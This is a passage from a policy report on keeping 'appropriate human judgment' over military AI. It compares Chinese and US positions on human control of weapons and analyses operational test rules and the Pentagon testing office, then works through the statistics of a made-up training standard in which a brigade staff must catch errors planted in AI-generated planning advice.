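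| JSP 936, 2024 | An expert checks output behind risky decisions | Unusual cases and a return to manual methods | Each project writes its own | Responsible officers and yearly statements; a faulty system goes out of use |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Training of users and approvers | Left to each state | None | Left to each state |

A multinational headquarters could adopt the British requirement without waiting for NATO to agree on a standard. For each use of Maven, it could write down who asks the question, who checks the answer and against what source, and then have an exercise evaluator observe whether those people do so.

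## What do Chinese military writers and diplomats say about the human role?

Chinese diplomats have called since 2021 for AI weapons to stay under human control, but their papers contain little about software that only advises, such as a brigade's planning tool. Chinese officers and defence scholars write more about how AI will change command. Most of the binding doctrine of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what a Chinese staff must do with a machine-drafted plan.

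### What each kind of source can show

Diplomatic papers carry the state's authority and are easy to obtain in English. They are good evidence of what China might accept in a treaty, but weak evidence of how its military units work, because diplomats write them for foreign governments.

Chinese military newspapers and journals reflect the PLA's own concerns more closely than diplomatic statements do. An article can show what worries an officer or what a research institute wants funded, but it is not an order. Foreign readers encounter much of this writing through American research, which may quote its most striking lines.

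The PLA's internal doctrine and regulations would show what its commanders must do, but nobody outside China can reliably check what they contain on AI. The US Army's planning manual, by contrast, is public.

### The diplomatic line from 2021 to 2025

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) calls for "relevant weapon systems" to be under human control, and for efforts "to ensure human suspension at any time". It also says states should treat humans as "the final subject of responsibility", hold people accountable for AI and give operators "necessary training". Suspension is the only one of these measures that would be easy to test, by ordering a drone to stop and recording whether it does.

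The ministry's call for "necessary human-machine interaction" across a weapon's life nearly matches the wording of NATO's governability principle and leaves as much open.

The military has publicly backed the diplomats' position. In a statement reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI*, defence ministry spokesman Wu Qian used the same language, saying China was willing to work with others so that such weapons always remain under human control. He did not explain what control requires of an operator.

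The 2025 arms control white paper, on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, goes slightly further. It says that "human beings rather than weapons should be the decisive element" in a war's outcome, an idea Mao Zedong made famous in 1938. It also says that one purpose of human control is "to prevent unauthorized actions". On training, it mentions only stronger "AI-related military ethics and security education" and gives no syllabus or standard.

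### What the "unacceptable" category excludes

China has proposed a treaty to ban some autonomous weapons. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) separates "unacceptable" weapons, which states would prohibit, from "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

- it is lethal;
- no person intervenes in or controls it while it carries out its task;
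- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets";
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

According to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, China used the same five features in 2018 to define lethal autonomous weapons in general, but in 2022 it used them to define only the weapons that states should ban.

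The text is ambiguous about whether a weapon must have all five features to be banned. China's phrase "including but not limited to" might suggest that the list could grow, but China proposes a ban only for weapons "with all of the five characteristics". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a civil society account of the 2022 treaty talks in Geneva, likewise describes the five as "a package". If that is right, a weapon that lacks any one of the features would fall outside the proposed ban.

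| Imagined weapon | No human control | Cannot be stopped | Kills regardless of target | Learns beyond expectations | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that hunts radars by itself and cannot be recalled | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Swarm that picks people to attack, with an operator who can call it off | Arguable | No | No | Possibly | No |
| Machine that kills anyone in a valley, cannot be stopped and never learns | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
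| The same machine, but able to learn in unexpected ways | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four weapons are lethal. The third would be as dangerous to the people in the valley as the fourth, and arguably more predictable only in that it would certainly kill them.

The ban is narrow. If every weapon is lethal, the other four features can each be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, and the ban covers only one. An acceptable weapon must be under human control, a person must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must respect the law of war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. At most two combinations meet those conditions, one with unexpected learning and one without. That leaves at least 13 that are neither banned nor acceptable. Some of these hardly make sense, such as a weapon that is under full human control but cannot be stopped, so the count exaggerates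 the gap, but the machine in the third row does fall into it.

The ban would also add little to existing law. A weapon that kills regardless of its target is already unlawful, because it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. Few armed forces would want a weapon they could neither stop nor predict.

China argues that autonomy in some parts of an attack need not cause indiscriminate harm, so general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence and restrict peaceful uses of the technology. It favours a narrow ban modelled on the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which also bans one narrow class of weapon. Such a ban could still discourage states from developing the worst weapons. But most real systems would come under the rules for acceptable weapons, and China wants countries to decide "on their own specific measures" for those.

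The 2022 proposal gives even less guidance on advisory tools. In it, China argues that autonomy raises no humanitarian concern when it is outside the "killing chain", the steps that lead to an attack, and gives reconnaissance drones as an example. But two paragraphs later it lists the steps in that chain as observation, orientation, decision and action. A tool that ranks targets falls somewhere between observation and decision. An error at the observation stage, like the outdated entry for the school in Minab, can therefore go uncorrected through every later human choice.

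In November 2025, China's *Working paper* (2025) for members of the same weapons convention offered the principles "people centered and AI for good" and supported more talks in that forum. The paper does not repeat the five features, but it is short and general, so the omission does not show that China has abandoned them.

### Nuclear weapons and the Shenzhen meeting

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a briefing transcribed by the American Presidency Project that it was the first time the two countries had made this statement.

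The November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither government is likely to want to hand over to AI. It does not mention the warning systems that tell a leader an attack has begun, or software that might propose a response. A president with ten minutes to act on a false alarm from an AI system would still control the decision. On other military uses of AI, the two leaders agreed only that development should be "prudent and responsible".

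Nuclear weapons may still be the easiest place to start seeking agreement. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests there might be more room for agreements where AI and nuclear weapons meet than elsewhere in either field. Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania research centre that published it, has started a project to look for measures that Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept.

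In September 2026, Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Earlier that month, Chu (2026) reported in *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* that China and the United States remained divided on how to control AI in military systems, including nuclear ones.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. In the same interview, he said the agreement meant that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

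These versions would affect a headquarters very differently. If people must take part in any military decision, an officer would have to review the tool's choice of routes as well as the final plan. If the rule covers only the launch of major operations, one general's signature could satisfy it, and the staff could leave everything before that to the tool.

In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says China and the United States should strengthen communication and coordination on AI risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's proposal, not as a joint agreement, and does not mention military decisions. In a declaration issued the same day, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin promise talks on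 reducing nuclear risks but do not mention AI.

Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work. The 2024 statement is narrower but firmer, because both governments published the same point.

### China at the REAIM summits

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of international summits that each end with a non-binding document. China endorsed the document from The Hague in 2023, but not the ones from Seoul in 2024 or A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The United States also declined to endorse the A Coruña document. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, counted 40 endorsements soon after the A Coruña summit, compared with more than 60 for Seoul and more than 50 for The Hague.

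China still sent a delegation to Spain, led by Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry's arms control department. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Li promoted "human-centered military artificial intelligence" and repeated that weapons must always remain under human control. He also said that China would maintain "policy transparency". Publishing even one instruction on how Chinese officers should check AI advice would be one way to do that.

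Geopolitechs' account of the ministry's statement includes no reason for refusing to sign. Jin Liang, a reporter for the *Beijing Daily*, offered several. One was that principles such as "responsible use" were too vague, an objection that applies equally to "AI for good". Jin also argued that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs room to develop it without rules that could lock in a Western lead. The second argument explains the refusal better, since a country worried mainly about vagueness could propose tighter wording. But Jin is a journalist, and the government may have had other reasons.

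### Commanders and machines in "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military writers use the term "intelligentized warfare" for war in which AI and related technologies are central. Some see it mainly as an opportunity. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, calling it a "rare opportunity" to "overtake [competitors] on the curve".

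The speed of AI is both attractive and worrying. According to CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for people to control. If that happens, armed forces might have to hand control to machines. Some American writers call a similar idea "hyperwar".

That prediction is hard to reconcile with the diplomats' demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time. An operator with a working stop button may still be unable to tell, in the two seconds available, whether to press it. Testing the button would not reveal that the operator had no real control.

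An article on China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based site on relations between the two countries, warns that a high-speed intelligentized battlefield could escape commanders' control or "seduce" them. Either could turn an isolated incident into a confrontation that is hard to contain. Seduction resembles automation bias, but a fast and promising option may tempt a commander to act when they otherwise would not, as well as to choose the wrong plan.

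Other writers doubt that the PLA is ready. CSET's study draws on dozens of Chinese-language journal articles that describe technical obstacles to military AI, including problems with data. An advisory model trained on data from tidy exercises may give good advice in the next exercise but bad advice in a war, and a commander without combat experience may not notice the difference.

The PLA has also long doubted its officers' abilities. For about a decade its press has complained of the "five incapables", meaning commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Officers need these skills to find flaws in a machine's plan. A force whose officers lack them would find a planning tool most attractive, but those officers would be the least able to supervise it.

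Chinese writers on command also discuss how people and machines should share decisions, and whether an algorithm can replace the commander's art. A limited search found no translated text on either subject that gives staff officers a procedure, such as which calculations to leave to the machine or what to check before accepting its plan. Such texts may exist in Chinese journals or non-public manuals.

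### Party control as a reason for human control

The Chinese and American positions are similar in general terms. Both keep people responsible for what AI does but don't define the judgment they require. The two countries differ more in their reasons for these positions than in how they word them.

The PLA belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, and its units have political commissars who share authority with the commanders. A weapon that acts on its own would weaken both the Party's and the commander's control over the use of force. The white paper's phrase about preventing "unauthorized actions" fits this reading, because an action can be unauthorised even if it is lawful and militarily sensible. Under American mission command, by contrast, a subordinate is right to depart from a plan in order to achieve its purpose.

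The contrast is partial. The phrase could refer only to malfunctions or hacking, and a few words in a diplomatic text are not enough to establish why the PLA limits its machines. The American position has also moved closer to the Chinese one since June 2026, when the White House's NSPM-11 made respect for the chain of command a test of the Pentagon's AI systems.

If Party control is the main reason for keeping a human role, the Party would have grounds to oppose weapons that choose their own targets but to favour software that lets a senior headquarters see and direct more. Such a headquarters could use AI to bypass the officers whom the PLA's press criticises as weak. A person would still approve every action, as the diplomats promise, but the officers nearest the fighting would exercise less judgment than before. This is an inference from the PLA's structure, and no public evidence shows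 how often headquarters use AI this way.

Research tends to distinguish the PLA's ambitions for AI from its actual use. Stokes (2024), in testimony to a US congressional commission, treated the two separately and discussed the obstacles between them. To judge how Chinese staffs use AI advice, outsiders would need an account from a Chinese brigade similar to the three captains' account of Fort Polk.

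## Can human-factors standards and operational tests measure judgment?

Human-factors standards and operational tests can measure much of what a staff does with AI advice, such as how quickly people read it and how many of its errors they catch. They are much less able to show whether a commander chose well, because a choice between plans rarely has a known right answer. In an operational test, typical users try a system in realistic conditions before a force deploys it. US rules for these tests require evaluators to look at users as well as machines, but they set no pass mark for users and exclude generative AI.

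### Designing equipment around its users

Human-systems integration is the discipline of designing equipment around the people who will operate and maintain it. A programme that practises it decides early how many people a system needs, what skills they must have and what their screens must show. The Department of War describes the goal as better performance of the total system at the lowest cost of ownership.

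The main US policy, DoD Instruction 5000.95, covers seven fields: human factors engineering, manpower, personnel, training, safety and occupational health, survivability, and habitability. Two military standards that Risser and Lacson (2015) list as reference documents deal with human factors engineering. MIL-STD-1472 contains design criteria for features such as displays, controls and alarms. MIL-STD-46855 governs human engineering work during development, including the analysis of users' tasks and workload. These standards bind a supplier when the contract cites them.

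Requirements in this field usually set a number for something a tester can observe. The four in the table are invented examples for the imagined brigade's planning tool.

| Subject | Invented requirement | How a tester checks it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Map labels fill at least 20 minutes of arc at 60 cm from the eye | Measure the letters | Whether anyone compares the label with another source |
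| Timing | A changed route appears within two seconds | Use a stopwatch | Whether the travel time is right |
| Workload | Tasks take up no more than 80% of the time available | Time each task and add them up | Whether staff spend the time on the right checks |
| Error detection | Staff find at least 90% of planted errors | Plant errors and count | Whether the commander picks a good plan |

The legibility rule gives letter size as an angle because letters look smaller from farther away. Twenty minutes of arc, or a third of a degree, corresponds to letters about 3.5 mm tall at 60 cm. Anyone measuring with a ruler would get the same result, as would anyone timing with a stopwatch.

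The workload rule has more to do with judgment. Army and Marine Corps memoranda tell users to verify all of an AI tool's output. Checking all 120 facts in the brigade's three plans would take 90 minutes, and the staff has 30, so the workload is 300% of the time available. A human-factors engineer could show on paper that the staff cannot follow the instruction. Under the 80% limit, the staff has 24 minutes for checking, enough for 32 facts. The engineer could propose more people, fewer plans, or a display that shows each number's source beside it. But the workload analysis would not identify which 32 facts most deserve checking, a choice that takes judgment.

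The first three requirements are of a familiar kind, as is Directive 3000.09's requirement for an interface that trained operators readily understand. The fourth is harder to write because it needs a trial with known answers and a decision about which errors count. The *HSI Requirements Guide*, written for specialists who help with requirements documents, contains sample requirements from approved programmes and a list of commonly misunderstood terms, with suggestions for using them better. The term "appropriate" would probably benefit from similar guidance.

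### What testers must evaluate about people

The main US rules for operational tests of AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). They took effect on 9 December 2024 and concentrate on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. They would suit the kind of computer-vision model that marks possible targets for Maven's users. But they explicitly do not apply to generative AI, and the department plans to extend them when test procedures for it mature. The language model that drafts the brigade's plans therefore falls outside them. (Test plans must nevertheless account for "hallucinations", which the glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.)

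For the systems the manual does cover, the services' test agencies must collect data on how people and machines work together, including four items that relate to judgment.

| What testers must evaluate | What it could show about a staff | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How far users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside its normal limits | Whether officers know when travel times become unreliable | How often they must be right |
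| "The existence of confidence" between user and system | Whether officers are willing to rely on the tool | Whether the tool deserves it |
| Users' ability to recognise and react to unexpected behaviour | Whether they catch an invented phase line | The share they must catch |
| Accuracy, response time and workload | How often and how fast the work is done correctly | A measure of the strain on people |

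The item on unexpected behaviour comes closest to testing judgment, and the item on confidence is the weakest test of it. Officer A in the earlier example, who accepted 14 of 20 wrong recommendations, plainly had confidence in the tool. A trust questionnaire, which the manual does not prescribe, would record that confidence without showing that it was misplaced.

The manual uses "workload" to mean how much work the system can handle, whereas human-factors engineers use it to mean the demands on the operator. Elsewhere, the manual calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments" of operators. These might include eye tracking, heart rate or a questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index, on which people rate the mental demand, time pressure and effort of a task. Testers can use such measures to detect an overloaded crew, but a crew may also appear relaxed because it has stopped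 checking the system's output.

Whether accuracy captures decision quality depends on what testers count. The glossary defines accuracy as the percentage of a model's predictions that are correct. But elsewhere the manual describes the system as "including the human", which would let testers score the team's final decisions. In the example of 100 recommendations, the model scores 80 with either officer, and only the team scores of 82 and 86 show what each officer contributes. CNAS (2025) gives a related reason to prefer team scores, noting that technical measures of a module or system may not track operational performance.

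The manual also requires independent test data that developers never see and that allows for "spurious or erroneous inputs". These errors go into the model, whereas a planted error, as the term is used here, appears in the advice the user receives. A single test could cover both. If the test data contained an outdated entry listing a school as a barracks, the tester could see whether the tool passed the error on and, if so, whether the targeting officer noticed it.

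None of this has a pass mark. Each programme's test strategy must include a plan for evaluating the human-machine team, and testers must also evaluate the system against the Pentagon's five AI ethical principles. The manual refers them to the Responsible AI Toolkit for details of the principles, and the toolkit lets project teams choose their own measures of confidence. Other measures are in a companion manual, the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024).

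CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre on cybersecurity and software, explained in a briefing on Pentagon test policy that manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how to do it, so the guidebooks may contain more exact methods. One of them, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers the tests engineers run while a system is in development.

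### Twenty-nine errors without a miss

Suppose a programme writes the fourth requirement, that staff catch at least 90% of planted errors, and wants 95% confidence in the result. Staff whose true catch rate is 90% or lower should then have no more than a 5% chance of passing.

If each error is an independent trial and the true catch rate is *p*, the chance of catching all *n* errors is *p*ⁿ. At a 90% catch rate, that chance is 5.2% for 28 errors, just above the 5% cutoff, and 4.7% for 29. The smallest test that can support the claim is therefore 29 planted errors with no misses.

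A staff that catches only 74% of errors would still catch all ten in a ten-error test about 5% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. A perfect score on ten errors therefore supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that the staff catches at least about 74% of errors. If passing requires catching every error, Officer B, who caught 80% of wrong recommendations, would pass a ten-error test about 11% of the time and a 29-error test about once in 650 attempts.

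Higher standards require much larger tests. With no misses allowed, a tester needs 14 errors to show a catch rate of 80%, 59 to show 95% and 299 to show 99%.

The 29-error test also fails many good staffs. A staff that catches 95% of errors on average will still miss at least one of the 29 about three times in four. A longer test that allows a miss or two gives the same protection against passing bad staffs and fails fewer good ones.

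| Planted errors | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 90% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% |

Planning time is a smaller obstacle than the lack of independent trials. If testers hide one error in each of three plans and give the staff 45 minutes, ten rounds take seven and a half hours and include 30 errors. But these are not 30 independent trials, because a staff will tend to catch either all the bad routes or none of them, depending on whether it has a careful engineer.

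Suppose three staffs each face ten errors and catch all 30. If a fifth of the variation in catching errors comes from differences between staffs, a common correction divides the 30 by 1 + (9 × 0.2) = 2.8. This leaves the equivalent of about 11 independent trials, which is only enough to support a claim that staffs catch at least about 76% of errors. Ten staffs facing three errors each would give much stronger evidence, but assembling ten brigade staffs is expensive.

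The result also depends on which errors the testers choose. Twenty-nine misspelled unit names are easier to catch than 29 outdated entries in a target database, so a programme could reach 90% by planting easy errors. Testers could guard against this by drawing errors from the tool's logs, in the proportions in which they occur, and reporting results for the dangerous kinds separately. Even then, staff in a trial probably expect errors and look harder than they would after a month of almost always correct output.

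A staff that rejects everything would catch every planted error, so the test has to include sound advice too. To show with 95% confidence that staff accept at least 90% of sound items, the programme needs at least 29 sound items as well, and staff must accept all of them. In practice the test should include many more, because a trial in which half the advice is wrong would be unrealistic. A commander would not keep a tool that was wrong that often.

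### Measuring the choice of plan

Planted errors test whether a staff checks facts. When the commander decides which plan's risk to accept, there is usually no error to find, and the outcome is a poor measure of the commander's judgment because a bad plan can succeed by luck.

Testers could still measure part of this choice with pairs of problems. In one version of the valley problem, the town by the bridge is empty, and in the other, 4,000 civilians are still there. The tool recommends the same plan both times, with heavy artillery around the bridge. Before the trial, a panel of experienced officers agrees that the civilians should change the choice. A commander who accepts the plan in the first version and rejects it in the second has noticed the civilians and acted on that fact, and passes. Approving the plan in both is a miss, even if the staff wrote that they had considered civilian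 harm. The same arithmetic applies to these results, and 29 commanders could each face one pair. The result would describe commanders who use the tool in general, as an operational test should, and not any one of them.

Paired problems work only where experts agree in advance on how a fact should change the decision. For other decisions, such as whether to risk the reserve early, testers have to rely on experts to rate the commander's reasoning, with several raters scoring each case. Judgment is most contested in these cases, so a test programme could produce solid figures on errors and paired problems while its assessment of the hardest decisions still depended on raters' opinions.

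### Whether the testing office can check

The services' own agencies run operational tests. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983, oversees the tests independently and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. It decides whether a programme on its oversight list may depart from the AI test manual, so its strength affects whether anyone outside the programme insists on a trial with enough planted errors.

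In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its table of authorised civilian posts gives these totals.

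| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Sources differ on the starting figure. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites the same audit for a total of 126 positions, 106 of them filled, while Military Times reported 82 civilians. All three sources put the civilian staff after the cuts at 30. By January 2026 the office had regained 15 of the 59 posts it lost, according to GAO's table. Only one of the 15 was in land warfare, where a brigade's planning tool would most naturally fit.

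The list of programmes under oversight also shrank, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, but the number of programmes per civilian post still rose from about three to about four. Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Their office had lost most of its staff, which may have influenced their views, but the post counts support them. A halt to a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

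Some programmes may fall outside the office's oversight. A letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees (Senator Warren's office, 2026) quotes the audit's finding that the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast acquisition route in February 2026. An AI tool bought through that route would probably face no outside check on how its users perform.

The proposed budget would make matters worse. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) puts the account for operational test and evaluation at $348.7 million in 2025 and $336.1 million in 2026, and requests $112.4 million for 2027, a cut of two-thirds. Congress sets the final figure, and the 2026 defence act already requires the Pentagon to request enough for the testing office to do its job. Arms Control Today reports that the Senate committee's draft of the 2027 act would give the office the new task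 of ensuring that autonomous and AI systems work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt.

With 45 civilian posts, the office could probably oversee a few trials with planted errors each year, since these need staffs, officers to act as umpires and a statistician, which cost far less than missile launches. It could not oversee a trial for every advisory tool and every new model. Models will change often under the January 2026 AI strategy, and a tool that changed models three times a year would need three trials a year to keep its results current. The services' agencies would have to run most of these trials without close supervision, and a service that wants its tool in use has less reason to plant difficult errors.

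Trainers are also losing access to the testing office's findings. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to Senator Warren's office. A month later, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the department was ending the public reports. If a trial did show that crews missed a certain kind of error, units that use similar tools might never hear of it.

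### The test methods that NSPM-11 ordered

The White House's NSPM-11 required the defense secretary (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. Two White House officials review the methods first, and they will be published only "where appropriate", so officials could have met the deadline without any public sign. A limited news search found only coverage from June, so it is unclear whether the methods exist.

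They may have little to do with users in any case. The order mentions "conformity verification and sustainment of high-security AI systems", and the agency in charge specialises in codes and the security of information systems. A method for showing that nobody has tampered with a model is valuable, but it would not prevent a staff from misusing that model.

According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act requires the department to have a framework by June 2027 for assessing AI models across the department, with performance standards and testing procedures. The framework's drafters could include a planted-error trial among those procedures, set a minimum number of planted errors and participating staffs, and apply the trial to the generative tools that the 2024 manual leaves out.

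## How would "appropriate human judgment" be written as a training standard?

A trainer could turn "appropriate human judgment" into a standard by naming one task that requires it, such as checking a tool's recommendations, and stating how many mistakes a team may make in a fixed time. The US Army already describes much of its other work in this form, from throwing a grenade to attacking with a company. A limited search found no published Army or joint task for judging AI advice, although the format would suit one.

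### Task, conditions and standards

The Army's format has three main parts. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes fourth TC in series* (2025), which announced the newest guide to the format, describes the task as the specific action, the conditions as the circumstances in which soldiers perform it, and the standards as the benchmarks for success. A training and evaluation outline combines all three with a list of steps in one document.

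The U.S. Army's *Training and evaluation outlines = a starting point for assessments* (2024) explains a typical outline part by part: Task 07-CO-1092, "Conduct an Attack – Rifle Company (IBCT)". IBCT stands for infantry brigade combat team, and companies in other kinds of brigade have their own attack tasks. The conditions and standards describe the version of the attack that earns the top rating. Below them are the steps that, in the Army's view, lead to success. An observer marks each step GO if the company did it correctly, NO GO if it did not, or not applicable. Critical steps and steps that belong to the company's leaders receive special attention.

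The outline does not specify how a company must carry out a step. To decide whether a step succeeded, an observer may have to draw on doctrine, the unit's standing procedures and their own experience. The Army's format therefore already relies on observers' judgment.

Evaluators can then rate the company as trained, practiced or untrained. Under the U.S. Army's *FM 7-0, Training* (2021), a trained unit has no significant shortcomings, a practiced unit can do the basics, and an untrained unit cannot perform the task. Only the commander makes the final assessment, using other evidence if needed but giving the outlines the most weight. In an external evaluation, leaders from outside the unit's chain of command do the scoring.

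In the manual's invented example of a platoon exercise, the captain in charge sends a platoon that receives a NO-GO to a retraining site before it tries again. A platoon that receives a GO repeats the attack under harder conditions.

The Universal Joint Task List, the Joint Staff's catalogue of tasks that joint forces may have to perform, describes tasks in general terms and suggests measures such as hours or percentages, but commanders choose the conditions and required values for their own missions. A joint task on AI advice could supply a measure, such as the percentage of wrong recommendations that a headquarters catches, but each commander would still have to set the required percentage.

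The Army has written objectives for staff work before. *Development of the COBRAS III Performance Objectives*, a research product from the late 1990s, covers a brigade and battalion staff exercise. Its subjects include planning at several levels at once and the clearance of artillery fire. A trainer could add steps for checking AI advice to objectives like these, so that a brigade practised checking whenever it practised planning. A separate task for checking AI advice would be easier to score, because trainers would control which advice was wrong.

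### A standard for the brigade staff

Suppose the imagined brigade's tool produces 20 recommendations for defending the valley, covering targets, routes and supply moves. Trainers have planted errors in five of them. The following standard is invented, but it uses the Army's format.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Assess AI recommendations (brigade planning cell) |
| Conditions | Four officers, from operations, intelligence, engineering and logistics, have 45 minutes. They have the division's order, a map, the engineers' latest report, current intelligence reports, the supply schedule and the tool's 20 recommendations. They do not know how many are wrong. |
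| Standards | The cell catches at least four of the five errors, rejects no more than two of the 15 sound recommendations, and states its grounds for each rejection. |
| After a NO-GO | The cell retrains on the kinds of error it missed and repeats the task with 20 new recommendations. |
| After a GO | The cell repeats the task under harder conditions, such as a 30-minute limit or a failed network. |

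The five errors are a barracks that has become a school, a travel time of 50 minutes for a 90-minute route, a bridge too weak for the vehicles sent across it, a phase line missing from the division's order, and a fuel convoy assigned to two places at once. The officers can find each error with the materials in the room. Before the exercise, two people who did not write it solve it to confirm this.

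An observer scores four steps.

| Step | The observer marks GO if |
|---|---|
| 1. Divide the work (leader step) | The cell's leader gives each officer a share and puts the recommendations that could do the most harm first |
| 2. Check the recommendations (critical step) | An officer compares each one with at least one source other than the tool |
| 3. Record the decisions (critical step) | The form shows "accept" or "reject" for each recommendation, with evidence for every rejection |
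| 4. Brief the commander (leader step) | The leader lists the rejections and anything the cell could not check |

Between them, the officers have 180 minutes of working time, or nine minutes per recommendation. That is enough time to check each recommendation against one source, but not to follow the general instruction to verify everything in three plans.

The cell must state its grounds for a rejection so that lucky guesses earn no credit. A rejection counts as catching an error only if the cell identifies what is wrong. "The engineers' report limits this bridge to 40 tonnes" is enough, but "seems risky" is not. A recommendation that the cell does not reach in time counts as a rejection without grounds. It earns no credit if the advice was wrong, and it uses up one of the two allowed rejections if the advice was sound.

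The limits on missed errors and on rejected sound advice together measure calibrated reliance. If a cell rejected recommendations at random, its best chance of meeting both limits would be about 1.4%, from rejecting six, even if the observer ignored its reasons.

### Testing the pass mark

Five errors are too few to separate good cells from mediocre ones reliably. Suppose a cell truly catches 60% of errors and each error is an independent trial. It has a 7.8% chance of catching all five (0.6⁵) and a 25.9% chance of catching exactly four (5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4), so it meets the error limit 34% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a cell that truly catches 80% of errors meets the limit 74% of the time.

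These figures also limit what a commander can infer from a single test result. If half of a division's cells catch 60% of errors and half catch 80%, about 31% of the cells that meet the error limit will still be the weaker kind, compared with 50% of all cells.

The limit on rejecting sound advice causes more cells to fail when they should pass. A cell that rejects 5% of sound recommendations stays within the limit 96% of the time. Officer B in the earlier example caught 80% of wrong advice but rejected 12.5% of sound advice. A cell with those rates would meet both limits 53% of the time. Officer A, who caught 30% of wrong advice, would pass 3% of the time. The standard is good at stopping someone who approves almost everything, but it is rather harsh on a careful cell.

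Trainers could plant more errors, but adding them to the same set of 20 would make the share of wrong advice unrealistic. They could instead run several exercises with five errors each and either add up the scores or count the passes.

| Rule for the error limit | Cell that catches 60% passes | Cell that catches 80% fails |
|---|---|---|
| One exercise, 4 of 5 errors | 34% | 26% |
| Two exercises, 8 of 10 in total | 17% | 32% |
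| Three exercises, 11 of 15 in total | 22% | 16% |
| Four exercises, 15 of 20 in total | 13% | 20% |
| Six exercises, 22 of 30 in total | 9% | 13% |
| Pass two exercises in a row | 11% | 46% |
| Pass any one of three attempts | 71% | 2% |

Adding errors to the test does not help much if the pass mark stays at 80%. A cell that truly catches 80% has a true rate equal to the pass mark, so it fails more often over two exercises than over one. If the mark is about 73%, between the two cells' true rates, adding errors makes the test less likely to fail the stronger cell or pass the weaker one. Six exercises would take four and a half hours, which a brigade could spread over a few months.

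Under the Army's usual practice of retraining and trying again, a cell that learned nothing from its retraining would still have a 71% chance of a GO within three attempts, as the last row shows. To prevent this, the commander could judge the cell on its total score over all attempts. This would need no new paperwork, because the evaluation form the U.S. Army describes has room for several attempts at one task.

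A force deciding whether to field a tool may still want to see all 29 planted errors caught, as an operational test would require. A commander deciding whether a cell of four officers needs more practice can accept more doubt, because a cell that is wrongly failed loses only an afternoon, and a doubtful GO can be checked against the cell's performance in other exercises.

### Can steps capture judgment?

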